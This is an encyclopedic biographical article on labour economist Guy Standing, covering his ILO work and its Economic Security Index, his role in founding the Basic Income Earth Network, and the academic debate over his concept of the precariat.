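# Guy Standing's career: the International Labour Organization, university posts and the campaign for basic income

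## Education, early work at the International Labour Organization and the founding of BIEN, 1971–1998

Guy Standing (born 1948) is a British labour economist and one of the best-known advocates of basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement. From 1975 to 2006 he worked at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. In 1986 he helped found the association that is now the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). After leaving the ILO he held chairs at Monash, Bath and SOAS. His book *The Precariat* (2011), about people in unstable work, reached a wide public.

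Standing's career matters to the debate on basic income because he came to the idea by studying who has jobs, on what terms, and how much of those terms employers can change. Many of the idea's early defenders were philosophers or students of social policy. Standing also argued for it from inside the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions, both concerned with paid employment, together hold half the votes. He later helped to run trials of basic income and advised governments on it.

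The peace settlement after the First World War created the ILO in 1919. The organization is based in Geneva and is tripartite, meaning that representatives of governments, employers and workers govern it jointly. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government and one each for employers and workers, and every delegate votes individually. The conference adopts Conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them. A permanent staff, the International Labour Office, drafts these texts, collects statistics, carries out research and advises governments on request. As a member of this staff, Standing had no vote on standards, and any influence he had came through studies and advice.

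A basic income goes to each individual, whatever they earn or do. Most welfare states pay two other kinds of benefit. Social insurance goes to people who have contributed and then lose their job, fall ill or retire. Social assistance goes to households whose means fall below a set line, and it usually obliges the unemployed to look for work. The definition of a basic income leaves open how large the payment should be and how it should be funded. Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher who convened BIEN's founding meeting, told BIEN in a 2016 interview that this openness had been crucial to the network's vitality.

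### An economist at the ILO

Standing took a first degree in economics at the University of Sussex in 1971, then a master's degree at the University of Illinois and a doctorate at Cambridge. Salzburg Global's short biography, *Guy Standing*, lists the master's as labour economics and industrial relations and the doctorate as economics. Some accounts date the doctorate to 1977, but the thesis, *Labour Force Participation and Underdevelopment with Special Reference to Female Economic Activity*, is dated 1978, which is the safer year to use. By the time he completed it, he had been employed by the ILO for three years.

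Standing joined the ILO through its World Employment Programme, launched in 1969 because the ILO believed that growth in poor countries was not producing enough jobs and that governments should plan for employment directly. The programme recruited young economists on short contracts, and Standing's first research subject came from one of its projects, on population and employment.

Standing's thesis was on labour force participation, the share of people of working age who either have work or are looking for it. In a poor country the figure depends heavily on what the census-taker counts as work, because much of what women do, on family plots or in petty trade, earns no wage. *Female labour supply in an urbanising economy* (1976), one of Standing's first ILO working papers, dealt with women workers in Jamaica. *Labour force participation and development* (1978) has the same theme as his thesis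 and nearly the same title. In 1981 he published a book on unemployment and female labour in Kingston. He also produced studies with various colleagues of poverty in Guyana and the Philippines, of child work and of migration.

During the 1980s he turned to Europe and to labour market flexibility, the ease with which employers can change wages, hours, contracts and staff numbers. Unemployment in western Europe had climbed since the mid-1970s. A common explanation was that job protection, union bargaining and generous benefits had made labour markets too rigid, and that loosening them would restore jobs. Standing examined the question country by country. *Unemployment and labour market flexibility* (1986) covered the United Kingdom, Standing (1988) used the same title for a volume on Sweden, and a third, with Reija Lilja and Tuire Santamäki-Vuori, covered Finland in 1990. Britain and Sweden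 were useful to compare because the Thatcher government was weakening unions and employment protection, while Sweden kept strong unions and spent heavily on retraining and job placement.

"Flexibility" covers quite different changes, and much of the disagreement about it comes from treating them as the same. A firm can become more flexible by training its staff to do several jobs or by replacing permanent staff with temporary workers, but the second leaves workers worse off. In a working paper on the forms that flexibility was taking, Standing discussed labour costs, pay systems, job content and skills, and asked what each implied for employment policy.

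Of Standing's studies from these years, *Global feminization through flexible labor* (1989), an article in *World Development*, best shows how he worked. He examined how women's and men's employment was changing as governments pursued flexibility and structural adjustment, the packages of spending cuts and market opening that international lenders attached to their loans. Using international data on recent trends in women's economic activity in developing and industrialised countries, he concluded that employers were substituting women for men and turning many kinds of work into the sort of job they had traditionally given to women. The "feminization" in the title refers to both changes.

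The second claim is harder to establish than the first, and activity rates are not enough to establish even the first. If women's participation rises while men's falls, employers may have replaced men with women, or heavy industry may have shrunk while services grew, with no replacement in any single workplace. Standing saw at least part of this difficulty, as he also concluded that the subject needed new kinds of labour data that could show how employers controlled workers. By his own count, he has since carried out household and enterprise surveys in more than 25 countries. Such surveys became central to the Socio-Economic Security Programme, which he directed from 1999.

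As communist rule ended, Standing extended his flexibility research to the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. He published a book on the Soviet labour market in 1991, and in the early 1990s he directed the ILO's team for central and eastern Europe from Budapest. *A will to change the global cycle*, a 2000 review in Times Higher Education, is an outside source that supports this part of his biography. It describes him as having advised governments, employers and unions in the region on social policy reform. He later became director of the ILO's Labour Market Policies Branch. Standing's *Résumé* lists that post without dates, along with his place in the "transition team" that helped a new Director-General restructure the organisation in 1998–99.

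He also advised governments, as an economic adviser in the Prime Minister's Department in Malaysia in the 1980s and as a member of the advisory committee of the Russian Federal Employment Service from 1993 to 1996. The only source for both appointments is his résumé, where he does not describe what he recommended or whether anyone acted on it. He did publish a book on Russia, *Russian Unemployment and Enterprise Restructuring: Reviving Dead Souls* (1996). The subtitle refers to Gogol's novel about dead serfs who still count on paper. Standing applied it to workers whom Russian enterprises kept on their books with little work or pay, which made official unemployment look low. From 1987 to 1989 he was also a member of the commission on European employment led by Bruno Kreisky, the former Austrian chancellor.

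### The meeting at Louvain-la-Neuve

The initiative for BIEN came from Belgium. In December 1982 Van Parijs, then a young researcher at the University of Louvain, thought of an unconditional income for all as a way to deal with structural unemployment without relying on endless growth. He called it *allocation universelle*. According to the history of the network he wrote for BIEN, he formed a working group in the autumn of 1983 with two Louvain colleagues, Paul-Marie Boulanger from demography and Philippe Defeyt from economics. They wrote together under the pseudonym Collectif Charles Fourier, after the French utopian thinker.

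The group won an essay competition on the future of work run by the King Baudouin Foundation in Brussels. UCLouvain's *Allocation universelle* dates the prize to November 1984. The three researchers spent the prize money on a conference.

They first had to find people to invite. Van Parijs recalled in 2022 that he had thought the idea so clever that others must already have had it. A friend at the OECD sent him a British working paper from 1979 with much the same argument. He wrote to its author, but the letter came back because the man had just died. The paper contained no references to follow up. Other tips led to a Dutch trade union leader, a Swedish aristocrat living on Capri and the editor of a French magazine that had been defending a "social income" since the 1930s. In Britain, Bill Jordan, Annie Miller and Peter Ashby, who would all help to found BIEN, had already helped to found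 the Basic Income Research Group in London in 1984.

Sixty people met by personal invitation in Louvain-la-Neuve from 4 to 6 September 1986, including Standing, the German sociologist Claus Offe, the Dutch political theorist Robert van der Veen, and Jordan and Miller from the London group. Most of the participants had not known of one another before. At the final session several of them asked for a permanent association with a newsletter and regular conferences, and Standing proposed calling it the Basic Income European Network. The acronym, which means "good" in French and Spanish, decided the choice. BIEN's thirtieth-anniversary *Event Announcement* still gave the "good pun" as part of the reason for the name.

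Sources disagree about who first chaired the network. Van Parijs's history names three chairs from 1986, Offe, Standing and Ashby, who worked for Britain's National Council for Voluntary Organisations. The obituary of Offe that BIEN published after his death in October 2025 lists only Ashby and Offe as the first chairs, with Standing and the Italian Edwin Morley-Fletcher taking over in September 1988. Van Parijs's version is better supported, since he was there and explicitly dates Standing's term from 1986 to 2008. It also appears more often, but the pages that repeat it share much of their wording and so add little independent evidence. In both versions, Standing was in office by the second congress.

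Lists of BIEN's founders sometimes include people who joined later. Malcolm Torry, for many years its general manager, remembers attending the Paris congress of 1992. Karl Widerquist, a later co-chair, already supported basic income in those years but had not heard of the network. Both men gave their recollections to Lee and Prochazka (2026) for *How ‘lonely fighters’ built basic income’s first home*. The Brazilian senator Eduardo Suplicy joined as the congresses began to draw people from outside Europe, and by 1998 he was pressing the network to change its scope. Standing was a founder, but he did not call or pay for the founding meeting, and the Louvain group has the stronger claim to have started the network.

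### The first case for basic income

When Standing came to Louvain-la-Neuve, he and many others in the group had already written papers in favour of basic income, as he recalled in *An Anniversary Note* (Standing, 2011). In an interview recorded in June 2019 and published as *From forced labour to creative work* (Tazzioli and Standing), he said he had originally favoured it on ethical grounds, as a way of giving people security and freedom. He also said that, as a labour economist, he had expected the flexible labour markets that governments were then promoting to make workers less secure and society more fragmented.

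The labour-market argument starts from how welfare states had given most people security, through a stable full-time job that brought a predictable wage, a pension and a claim on social insurance. When employers can vary hours, pay and contracts more freely, part of the risk of a bad month passes from the firm to the worker. Insurance that depends on a steady contribution record then covers fewer people. Means-tested assistance suits irregular earnings badly, because the state withdraws it as wages rise and claimants must reapply when wages fall. A payment that does not depend on employment status avoids both problems.

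In the 2019 interview, Standing argued that a right to work means something only if a person is free to turn down a job, and that someone who takes any job out of desperation is not exercising a right. He has in mind what political philosophers call republican freedom, which means not being at the mercy of people with unaccountable power.

Standing was seventy-one when he described what he had thought at thirty-eight, and he may have simplified the story. His writing from the 1980s supports the labour-market part of his account. *Meshing labour flexibility with security* (Standing, 1986) discussed British unemployment in the first issue of that year's *International Labour Review*, the ILO's own journal, months before the Louvain meeting. Two years later the ILO issued *European unemployment, insecurity and flexibility* (1988), a 38-page working paper subtitled *A social dividend solution*.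 "Social dividend" is an older name for basic income. The paper's catalogue entry lists the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf beside Standing. A second record includes both guaranteed income and profit sharing among its subject terms, which suggests that Standing already thought of the payment as a share in the economy's returns as well as a form of relief. For the ethical part of his account, the relevant source is his contribution to Van Parijs's collection *Arguing for Basic Income* (1992), subtitled "ethical foundations for a radical reform".

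Van Parijs had begun with people who had no job, while Standing put more weight on people whose jobs no longer protected them. A trade unionist would object that if flexible contracts cause the insecurity, governments should restrict them. The title of Standing's 1986 article suggests that he preferred to combine flexibility with security. That choice makes sense only if governments cannot restore the old protections, or if restoring them would eliminate too many jobs. Employers might also pay less once the state guarantees part of everybody's income, although workers' power to refuse bad jobs pushes wages up. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the size of the payment.

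The main objection, put more bluntly in the publisher's description of the 1992 volume, is that hard workers would be supporting loafers. Standing later replied that much useful work, above all care, is unpaid, and that a basic income would let people do more of it. This answers the objection for carers and volunteers, but the case for including people who do neither paid nor unpaid work has to rest on security and freedom as rights.

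Basic income had little support inside the ILO. Standing recalls that the director of its Social Security Department used the phrase "bad, mad and dangerous to know". His is the only account of the remark, but the hostility is easy to understand. The ILO's main Convention on social security, from 1952, sets minimum standards for benefits that cover particular events, such as sickness, unemployment and old age. A payment to everybody, regardless of such events, does not fit that design.

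Standing later said that he had predicted in a 1980s paper that social policy would drift towards workfare, which makes benefits conditional on work, before basic income entered the mainstream. In 2011 he thought the drift towards workfare had happened, especially in the United States and Britain.

### From co-chair to honorary co-president

The new association nearly failed early on. The founders had meant to meet every year, but a congress planned for Maastricht in 1987 fell through, and members heard nothing until the first newsletter in February 1988. A second congress took place in Antwerp that September, and the network adopted its statutes the same year. It then met every two years. Standing stayed on as co-chair, serving with Morley-Fletcher until 1998 and with the German sociologist Ilona Ostner from 1996 to 2004. A report of the 1998 Amsterdam congress by the Citizen’s Income Trust,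 the British association for basic income, confirms that Ostner and Standing were co-chairs and gives his affiliation as the ILO.

In September 2002 Standing convened BIEN's ninth congress at the ILO's headquarters in Geneva. He later edited a volume from it, *Promoting Income Security as a Right*. The ILO's social security director had once mocked basic income, so hosting the congress marked a change, though it committed the organisation to very little.

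The largest change in these years was the network's move beyond Europe. Suplicy began to argue for a world network in 1998, and Standing sympathised from the start. Van Parijs resisted because he knew how hard it had been to keep even a small European network going, and he believed that basic income made sense only in countries with a developed welfare state. Others feared a loss of focus, or thought that members could not afford to travel to congresses on other continents. By 2004 a quarter of the life members lived outside Europe, and in January of that year President Lula of Brazil signed Suplicy's law for a "basic citizenship income". Van Parijs dropped his opposition, and on 20 September 2004 the General Assembly in Barcelona turned the Basic Income European Network into the Basic Income Earth Network, keeping the acronym that Standing had proposed.

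Standing and Suplicy chaired the enlarged network together until 2008. Standing then became an honorary co-president, a title with no executive duties that BIEN reserves for former co-chairs who remain active and are confirmed by the General Assembly. Offe and Suplicy held the title with him. Southbank Centre's 2026 speaker biography, *Guy Standing*, still lists him as co-president.

BIEN marked its fortieth anniversary at its 25th congress, in Toronto from 20 to 22 August 2026. Participants came from 25 countries and gave more than 120 presentations, according to Mureithi's *BIEN Congress 2026 Reflections* (2026). The organisers concluded that basic income works best as a foundation, alongside public services and other social programmes. Standing had similarly described it in 2019 as one part of a wider progressive politics.

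## Directing the ILO's Socio-Economic Security Programme, 1999–2006

Juan Somavia, a Chilean diplomat, became Director-General of the ILO in March 1999 and made "decent work" its central aim. The phrase covered fundamental rights at work, employment, social protection and social dialogue (talks between governments, employers and unions). Standing, who had served on Somavia's transition team, then took charge of the new Socio-Economic Security Programme. Its job was to measure how secure working people were, using figures that could be compared between countries.

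In his preface to the programme's main publication, *Economic Security for a Better World* (2004), Somavia wrote that the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, had asked for data that would quantify insecurity and help to measure decent work. He cited a strategic framework for 2002–05. The programme was already running by then, so the Governing Body was probably endorsing an existing project.

The Dutch government and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations helped pay for the work. The advisory board included the inequality economist Tony Atkinson and Standing's BIEN colleagues Offe, Van Parijs and Suplicy. Early fieldwork took place around Ahmedabad with the Self-Employed Women's Association of India (SEWA), which organises women in informal work.

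### Seven kinds of security

The programme divided work-related security into seven forms. The table also gives scores for the United States, the example used below to show how the index works.

| Form of security | What it covers | Weight | US input score | US overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | An assured income, through minimum wages, social security and progressive taxes | 2 | 0.556 | 0.739 |
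| Representation | A collective and individual voice, through independent unions and the right to strike | 2 | 0.598 | 0.517 |
| Labour market | Enough opportunities to work | 1 | 0.667 | 0.793 |
| Employment | Protection against arbitrary dismissal | 1 | 0.115 | 0.575 |
| Job | A recognised occupation or career, with room to advance | 1 | 0.417 | 0.669 |
| Work | Protection against accidents, illness and excessive hours | 1 | 0.222 | 0.656 |
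| Skill reproduction | Chances to gain, keep and use skills | 1 | 0.476 | 0.775 |

Employment security and job security are easy to confuse. A worker has employment security but not job security if the firm cannot dismiss them but can move them from post to post.

Standing and his team considered income and representation the most important forms of security. Social insurance was designed for events that strike individuals at different times, but a financial crisis or a drought hits whole populations at once, and the informal networks that poor people rely on fail when everybody needs them. The team therefore concluded that protection had to be in place before the shock, as an income floor that people have as a right. They prioritized representation because people without a voice cannot defend whatever other security they have.

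The team considered the other five forms of security partly negotiable. Strong employment security might discourage a worker from taking a sensible risk, and strong job security might delay new technology. This matches Standing's position in the 1980s. A trade unionist could object that protection against dismissal often allows workers to speak up, so bargaining it away may weaken representation too.

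The team tested its ordering by relating five of the securities to income and representation security. Income security was associated with all five. Representation security was associated with employment, job and work security, but had no significant link to labour market or skills security. The regressions cannot show which came first, however, because a country that becomes rich can afford better pensions, safer factories and more schools at the same time.

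Two rules for judging policy completed the framework. Under the "security difference principle", a policy is just only if it improves the position of the least secure. Under the "paternalism test", it must not impose controls on some people that the freest in society do not face. A benefit that obliges poor mothers to attend classes would fail this test even if it reduced poverty. The team also insisted that security should cover all work, including unpaid care. Even without data, these principles come close to an argument for basic income.

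### How the index worked

For each form of security, the team collected three kinds of indicator. Input indicators covered laws and the ratification of ILO Conventions. Process indicators covered the means of implementing them, such as labour inspectors and public spending. Outcome indicators covered results, such as the share of workers with a pension or a collective agreement. Critics had faulted the United Nations' Human Development Index for leaving out laws and institutions, without which a good result may not last.

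Since the indicators came in different units, the team put each on a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula that the Human Development Index uses:

score = (actual value − minimum value) ÷ (maximum value − minimum value)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values any country reached. National laws counted twice as much as ILO Conventions, and outcomes twice as much as inputs or processes. In the composite Economic Security Index, income and representation also counted double.

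The United States came 25th of 90 countries, and the published tables make it possible to retrace its score. Its seven input scores, with income and representation counted twice, average 0.467. France had the highest such average, 0.943, and Colombia the lowest, 0.302. The formula gives

(0.467 − 0.302) ÷ (0.943 − 0.302) ≈ 0.26

which agrees with the published input score of 0.261. The published process and outcome scores are 0.662 and 0.762. With outcomes counted twice, the final score is

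(0.261 + 0.662 + 2 × 0.762) ÷ 4 = 0.612

A plain weighted average of the seven overall scores in the table would have been 0.664. The difference comes from scaling the results a second time, against the best and worst countries. If Colombia had passed better labour laws, the American score would have fallen even if nothing had changed in the United States.

The ranking also depends on the double weight given to outcomes. If inputs, processes and outcomes had counted equally, the United States would have scored 0.562 and dropped to about thirtieth, behind Greece, Latvia, Bulgaria and Croatia. The team defended the double weight by saying that it described reality better in sensitivity tests. That defence is weak because it assumes that one already knows roughly what the ranking should be.

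Sweden came first with 0.977, followed by Finland, Norway and Denmark, and Nepal came last with 0.051. The team also sorted countries into four groups. All the western European countries were among the 24 "pacesetters", which did well on laws, institutions and results. The United States was a "pragmatist", with good results but weak legal commitments. It had not ratified key ILO Conventions and did not require employers to give notice of dismissal. "Conventionals", such as Russia, had the laws but not the results. Another 41 countries were in the "much to be done" group.

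The index counts legal commitments as inputs, so a country can score well despite weaker institutions and outcomes. Benin scored slightly higher than New Zealand for representation, 0.503 against 0.491, solely because of its input score. New Zealand did better on both institutions and outcomes. Most of the data are for 1999, and when a figure was missing, the ILO team either estimated it or left the country out. The team reported the index to three decimal places, although it warned against "misplaced precision" in survey results.

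A national score also cannot show who within a country is insecure. Sweden could score 0.977 and still have a sizeable minority on short contracts and irregular pay, the people Standing would later call the precariat. The programme had to rely on surveys to learn about them.

### Findings from the surveys

The household surveys, called People's Security Surveys, covered about 48,000 people in 15 countries. A second set covered more than 10,000 firms, mostly in manufacturing, in 11 countries. Both sets included questions on matters that official statistics often miss, such as unpaid wages and whether women kept control of their earnings.

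The samples were very uneven. In Pakistan the team interviewed only transport workers in Karachi. In Argentina, Brazil and Chile it covered only big cities, and in the Indian state of Gujarat it deliberately included a large share of women. The listed samples, including two of the three Ukrainian rounds, total about 48,000, with more than a third of that from Ukraine. The surveys are therefore better evidence about particular places than about the world, and the team advised against comparing countries.

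In Tanzania, only 9% of men and 8% of women had heard of a scheme that paid cash grants for school attendance, and about 2% had received one. The team used such results to argue that selective benefits often fail to reach the people they are meant for. Low awareness does not prove that a universal payment would be better value, but it is a drawback of means-tested schemes that budget figures do not show.

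The team found wide support, among rich and poor and among men and women, for a minimum income below which nobody should fall. It also found support for providing income security regardless of employment status. These findings are encouraging for advocates of basic income, though people can support such a floor and still prefer a means-tested benefit. People who were insecure themselves were more inclined to favour basic security for all, but they could also be more intolerant and more willing to accept discrimination at work.

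Somavia discussed the finding on happiness in his preface. Across the 49 countries with data on both, the Economic Security Index correlated fairly strongly (0.555) with a national happiness index. The happiness index divided average life satisfaction by how widely satisfaction varied, so a country scored higher if its people were more satisfied or if their satisfaction varied less. When the team looked at each form of security separately, income and job security were associated with more happiness, while skills security was associated with less. The team suggested that education raises expectations that dull jobs then fail to meet.

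That explanation is plausible, but the statistics are weak evidence for it. Countries that did well on one form of security usually did well on the others, with correlations between about 0.72 and 0.88, and 49 countries are too few to separate the effects of each form reliably. Somavia expected questions about the statistics and said that the general link made common sense.

The findings on globalisation also need care. The team reported that countries which opened their economies early in their development were less secure. But its measure divided trade and capital openness by income per head, which makes a poor country look more open than a rich one with the same trade. Poor countries are also less secure, so some of the link results from how the measure was built. The link between social spending and security has a related problem, because the process indicators included public spending.

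A more convincing, though less surprising, finding was that security tended to be lower where income was more unequal. The correlation between security and the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, was −0.474.

The last chapter, on policy, presented basic income as a long-term objective, with pensions for all old people, grants for carers and dividends from natural resources as steps towards it. The team also proposed a monthly "freedom grant" for every Iraqi after the 2003 war, financed by oil sales and foreign aid. Standing had made the case for basic income in an official ILO publication, but the organisation had not adopted the idea. Somavia stated in the preface that the analysis did not commit the ILO to particular policies.

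### The decent work indexes and the resistance to them

In 2003 Florence Bonnet, José Figueiredo and Standing described a "family" of decent work indexes in the *International Labour Review*. The index for countries was built from the seven securities. The index for workplaces used the firm surveys and left out labour market security, which a single employer cannot provide. It gave a firm credit for training its staff, recognising a union and paying its lowest-paid workers at least half its average wage, among other things. The index for individuals combined circumstances with perceptions, such as whether someone had a stable income and whether they felt well off compared with their neighbours.

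In several countries, firms with higher scores had better productivity and employment growth. The team reasonably concluded that decent treatment was at least compatible with profit. This does not show that better treatment made firms successful, since successful firms can also afford to treat people better.

The Human Development Index was the obvious model because governments paid attention to their rankings, but the ILO's members did not want to be ranked. *Pathology of Path Dependency?* (Baccaro and Mele, 2012), a study of the ILO's attempts at reform, is the main source for what happened next. Lucio Baccaro had worked at the ILO's research institute, and he and Mele thanked Standing for his comments, so they were not complete outsiders. However, they relied on the ILO's own records of its meetings.

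In 2003 the ILO told an international conference of labour statisticians that Standing's programme was completing a decent work index, which it would publish in annual reports. Some participants doubted that the concept made sense where most people were self-employed or had to accept any job they could find. The employers' delegates were sceptical. According to the conference record, participants "overwhelmingly opposed" combining the indicators into an index that ranked countries.

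Baccaro and Mele traced the resistance to a disagreement that the phrase "decent work" had hidden. Employers took the phrase to mean chiefly more jobs, while unions took it to mean chiefly rights, above all the right to organise. Many governments in the global South prioritised growth. All of them could support the phrase while it stayed vague, but the weights in an index would have favoured some of their priorities over others.

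There were also reasonable technical doubts, as the American example shows, but Baccaro and Mele did not think they were decisive. They thought a composite index of decent work would be no more arbitrary than the Human Development Index or the World Bank's rankings of business regulation. Some of the experts the ILO convened in 2008 also argued for a composite.

The programme nevertheless published its own ranking in 2004. The ILO report described an online database for internal and external users, but Baccaro and Mele wrote that the data were not available for analysis even to the ILO's own researchers. They did not say who was responsible. Without the data, other scholars could not properly check the index or improve on it.

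### Standing's criticism of the ILO

Standing left the ILO in 2006. In *The ILO* (2008), an article in *Development and Change*, he argued that the organisation was trying to set standards, give technical assistance and generate knowledge without the professional capacity for all three. He returned to the subject in *New Political Economy* in 2010.

In *An Ailing ILO*, an interview published by Dissident Voice in December 2008, Standing said that ILO researchers had found market reforms were harming the former communist countries. But the organisation depended on funds for technical assistance, he said, and did not want a quarrel with the World Bank. He said the evidence was "dismissed, then it was kept quiet". Standing had directed the ILO's work in the region, so he was well placed to know, but he was also describing the reception of research close to his own.

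Standing also objected to how the ILO was governed. Unions and employers' associations represented far fewer people than they once had, yet they kept their seats and had begun to fill senior management posts. He said this led to policy based on horse-trading rather than facts.

He also accused the ILO of "labourism", his word for tying rights and benefits to paid employment, which leaves out care and voluntary work. The seven securities had been meant to get away from this, but did so only partly, because several of their indicators, such as union membership and notice of dismissal, apply only to people with an employer.

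On governance, Baccaro and Mele largely supported him. They found that unions and employers, who could agree on little else, worked together in 2002 to keep other organisations at a distance. A resolution that year required the ILO to consult unions and employers about its relations with civil society groups. In the debate, only the French government's representative expressed concern on record for vulnerable people whom neither side represented well.

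Baccaro and Mele were more sympathetic than Standing to the ILO's leaders on standards. Standing called the 1998 Declaration, which committed every member to a few core labour standards, a historic mistake that pushed the other Conventions aside. Philip Alston, an international lawyer, had made a similar case in 2004, and the Canadian legal scholar Brian Langille had defended the Declaration in reply. Baccaro and Mele's figures help to explain the leaders' choice. Five years after its adoption, a typical Convention had fewer than 13 ratifications, while the 1999 Convention on the worst forms of child labour, one of the core subjects, had 150. Standing could reply that governments most readily ratify the least burdensome Conventions, but the older system he wanted to protect was still not reaching many countries.

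Standing's sharpest charge was that decent work was a platitude that the ILO "deliberately" did not measure. Somavia's preface is evidence against this, at least as it applies to him in 2004. In it, he presented the programme's data as a contribution to measuring decent work, and wrote that people would contest parts of the analysis and that "this is how it should be". Several other ILO departments were also working on indicators in the early 2000s.

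The later record is closer to Standing's account. After the 2003 conference the ILO largely gave up the effort for some years. In 2007 its staff advised the Governing Body that a composite index was technically dubious. Baccaro and Mele interpreted this advice as a way of heading off criticism. Employers then argued that each country should define decent work for itself. The unions wanted figures on the right to organise, but they too saw little use in a ranking. In November 2008, a few weeks before the Dissident Voice interview appeared, the Governing Body approved a set of indicators on condition that nobody used them to rank countries. "Deliberately" is therefore a fair description of what many of the ILO's members wanted, but it is less fair to the staff who had tried to measure decent work, including Standing's own.

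Standing left the ILO after 31 years. Neither his interview nor Baccaro and Mele's history gives a reason, and no source connects his departure to the failure of his plan for an annual index. Baccaro and Mele wrote that the ILO closed the programme "a few years" after the 2004 report, so it is not clear whether it closed before or after he left. They also wrote that the decent work indicators the programme had prepared "disappeared from sight".

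## Professor and author at Monash, Bath and SOAS, 2006–2026

Standing moved directly from the ILO into university posts. He was Professor of Labour Economics at Monash University in Melbourne from April 2006 to February 2009, and Professor of Economic Security at the University of Bath from August 2006 to January 2013. He then held the chair in development studies at SOAS, the University of London's college for the study of Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Since October 2015 he has been a Professorial Research Associate there.

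The Monash and Bath posts overlapped by two and a half years, and Standing does not explain in his résumé how he divided his time between Australia and England. Gresham College's speaker biography, *Professor Guy Standing*, has the same dates in the same wording, so it does not independently confirm them. The résumé has no dates for the SOAS chair, but openDemocracy, a British political website, was describing him as a professor there by March 2014.

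The Academy of Social Sciences, a British learned society, elected him a Fellow in 2009. On his author page, the World Economic Forum wrongly calls the society the "British Academy of Social Sciences"; the British Academy is a separate body. In 2020 the University of Sydney appointed him an honorary professor.

### The argument of *The Precariat*

Standing had been working towards his best-known book for more than a decade. According to the Dutch sociologist Jan Breman, one of his sharpest critics, Standing wrote about "flexiworkers" in 2002, replaced that word with "precariat" in 2009, and presented the theory to general readers in 2011.

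Standing (2011) argued in *The Precariat* that labour market flexibility had broken up the old class structure, and he described seven groups. A tiny elite of the very rich is at the top. The "salariat" have stable full-time jobs with pensions and paid holidays, mostly in large companies and government. "Proficians" (from "professional" and "technician") earn high incomes on contract and do not want a permanent post. The shrinking core of manual employees, the old working class for whom governments had designed the welfare state, ranks below them in income. The precariat comes next, alongside the unemployed and a detached group whom Standing called "socially ill misfits".

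Standing defined the precariat mainly by its lack of the seven forms of security that his ILO programme had measured. Low pay alone does not put someone in it, since a badly paid apprentice may be building a career. He also looked at the six sources of what he called social income: what a household produces for itself, wages, help from family and community, benefits from an employer, benefits from the state, and returns on savings. People in the precariat depend almost entirely on wages. They may earn as much in a given month as a salaried neighbour, but they have much less to live on if they fall ill.

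People in the precariat also lack an occupational identity. A docker or a miner belonged to a community with its own customs and could expect to see the same colleagues for years. Standing thought that people who expect to leave soon have less reason to build such ties. The precariat also has to accept the authority of managers without the security that the old working class received in return.

Standing distinguished "labour", done for pay, from "work", which includes care, study and community activity. "Work-for-labour" is the unpaid effort needed to get or keep paid labour, such as applying for jobs, retraining, queueing and filling in forms to prove eligibility for a benefit. He argued that employers exploited the old working class mainly during paid hours, while the precariat also loses much of its own time. A basic income would give people some support during those hours, which neither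 wages nor social insurance cover.

The book's subtitle is *The New Dangerous Class*. Standing called the precariat a "class-in-the-making" because its members share similar conditions but do not yet act together. He feared that insecure people would support politicians who blamed migrants. His example was Prato, a textile city near Florence with a long left-wing tradition. Thirty-eight Chinese workers arrived in 1989, and by 2008 there were 45,000, about a fifth of the population. Local Italian firms cut 11,000 jobs between 2000 and 2010. After the financial crisis, the anti-immigrant Northern League took power in the city and ordered night raids on Chinese workshops.

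Standing wrote "This is not a prediction" and called the danger a "disturbing possibility". He thought the same people might also demand a better society, with basic income as part of it. Some journalists have still treated the book as a prophecy, including a Danish newspaper that ran the headline "Guy Standing foresaw the shift to the right" in 2021.

In 2014 Standing divided the precariat into three groups with different politics. "Atavists" come from old working-class communities and are the most likely to listen to populists. "Nostalgics" are migrants and minorities who mostly keep out of politics but have occasional days of rage. "Progressives" are educated people whose qualifications have not led to the careers they expected, and he placed most of his hopes in them.

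The sociologist William Robinson disputed the link between the precariat and the far right. He pointed out that most of Donald Trump's support in 2016 came from better-off people, with average incomes above $70,000, and argued that such movements draw on those who fear falling into the precariat. This seriously weakens the claim that the precariat is the far right's base, although income is an imperfect test because Standing defined the precariat by insecurity. In both accounts, the fear of losing security helps the far right.

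### Who coined the word

Standing popularised the word "precariat" but did not coin it. He wrote in the book that French sociologists had used it in the 1980s for temporary and seasonal workers. In Italy, *precariato* had come to mean precarious existence as a normal way of living. In Germany, the word also covered jobless people with no hope of social integration, and in Japan it meant the working poor. The EuroMayDay protests, which began in Milan in 2001 with about 5,000 people, had already made precarious work a political cause and included basic income among their demands.

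The mistake is still common. In 2017 the Danish magazine Zetland called Standing the economist behind the term, according to the list of *Articles & Interviews* on his website. In *On The Precariat with Guy Standing*, the podcasters Ashtari and McElhone more accurately credited him with "redefining and revitalizing" it. He added the claim that the precariat is a distinct and global class.

### Is it a class?

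Breman rejected that claim in *A Bogus Concept*, his review for New Left Review. He argued that Marxists have always used "proletarians" to mean people who own nothing and must sell their labour to live. In his view, Standing could place the precariat outside the working class only by limiting that class to people in stable, unionised jobs. Breman also noted that nearly two-thirds of British people aged 25 to 34 called themselves working class, partly because their jobs were precarious.

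The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright made a more exact case against calling the precariat a class in *Is the Precariat a Class?*, published in a 2016 special issue of the Global Labour Journal about Standing's work. In Marxist theory, classes have opposed material interests, as when employers gain from lower wages and workers lose. Wright argued that the interests of the precariat and the working class are not opposed enough to make them two classes. He added that the best strategies for making a living differ between parts of the precariat, so it is not unified enough to be a class.

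Standing responded to Wright and his other critics in the same issue, but his arguments are easiest to follow in his earlier answer to Breman, *Why the precariat is not a "bogus concept"*. Standing (2014) began by saying that ways of looking at the world are "more or less useful" and rarely wholly right or wrong. He then listed three features of the precariat: it has unstable labour and much unpaid work, it lives on wages without the usual benefits, and it has fewer rights than other groups. He called it the first mass class in history to lose rights systematically.

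He also argued that workers with secure jobs can be expected to push their unions to protect their position relative to the precariat. The two groups' interests do conflict, for example when a union accepts temporary contracts for new recruits to protect its existing members. But both groups would gain from a higher minimum wage or stronger bargaining rights, and the same person may move between secure and insecure jobs. Wright's first objection therefore still holds. Standing's division of the precariat into three groups, two of which disagree over migration, also supports the second.

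As evidence that the precariat was new, Standing cited an American estimate that 46% of people in low-wage jobs had a university education in 2012, compared with 17% in 1968. Part of that rise came from the growth in university attendance over the period. The figure explains why he expected frustration among the educated, but it does not show that they belong to the same class as cleaners and farm labourers.

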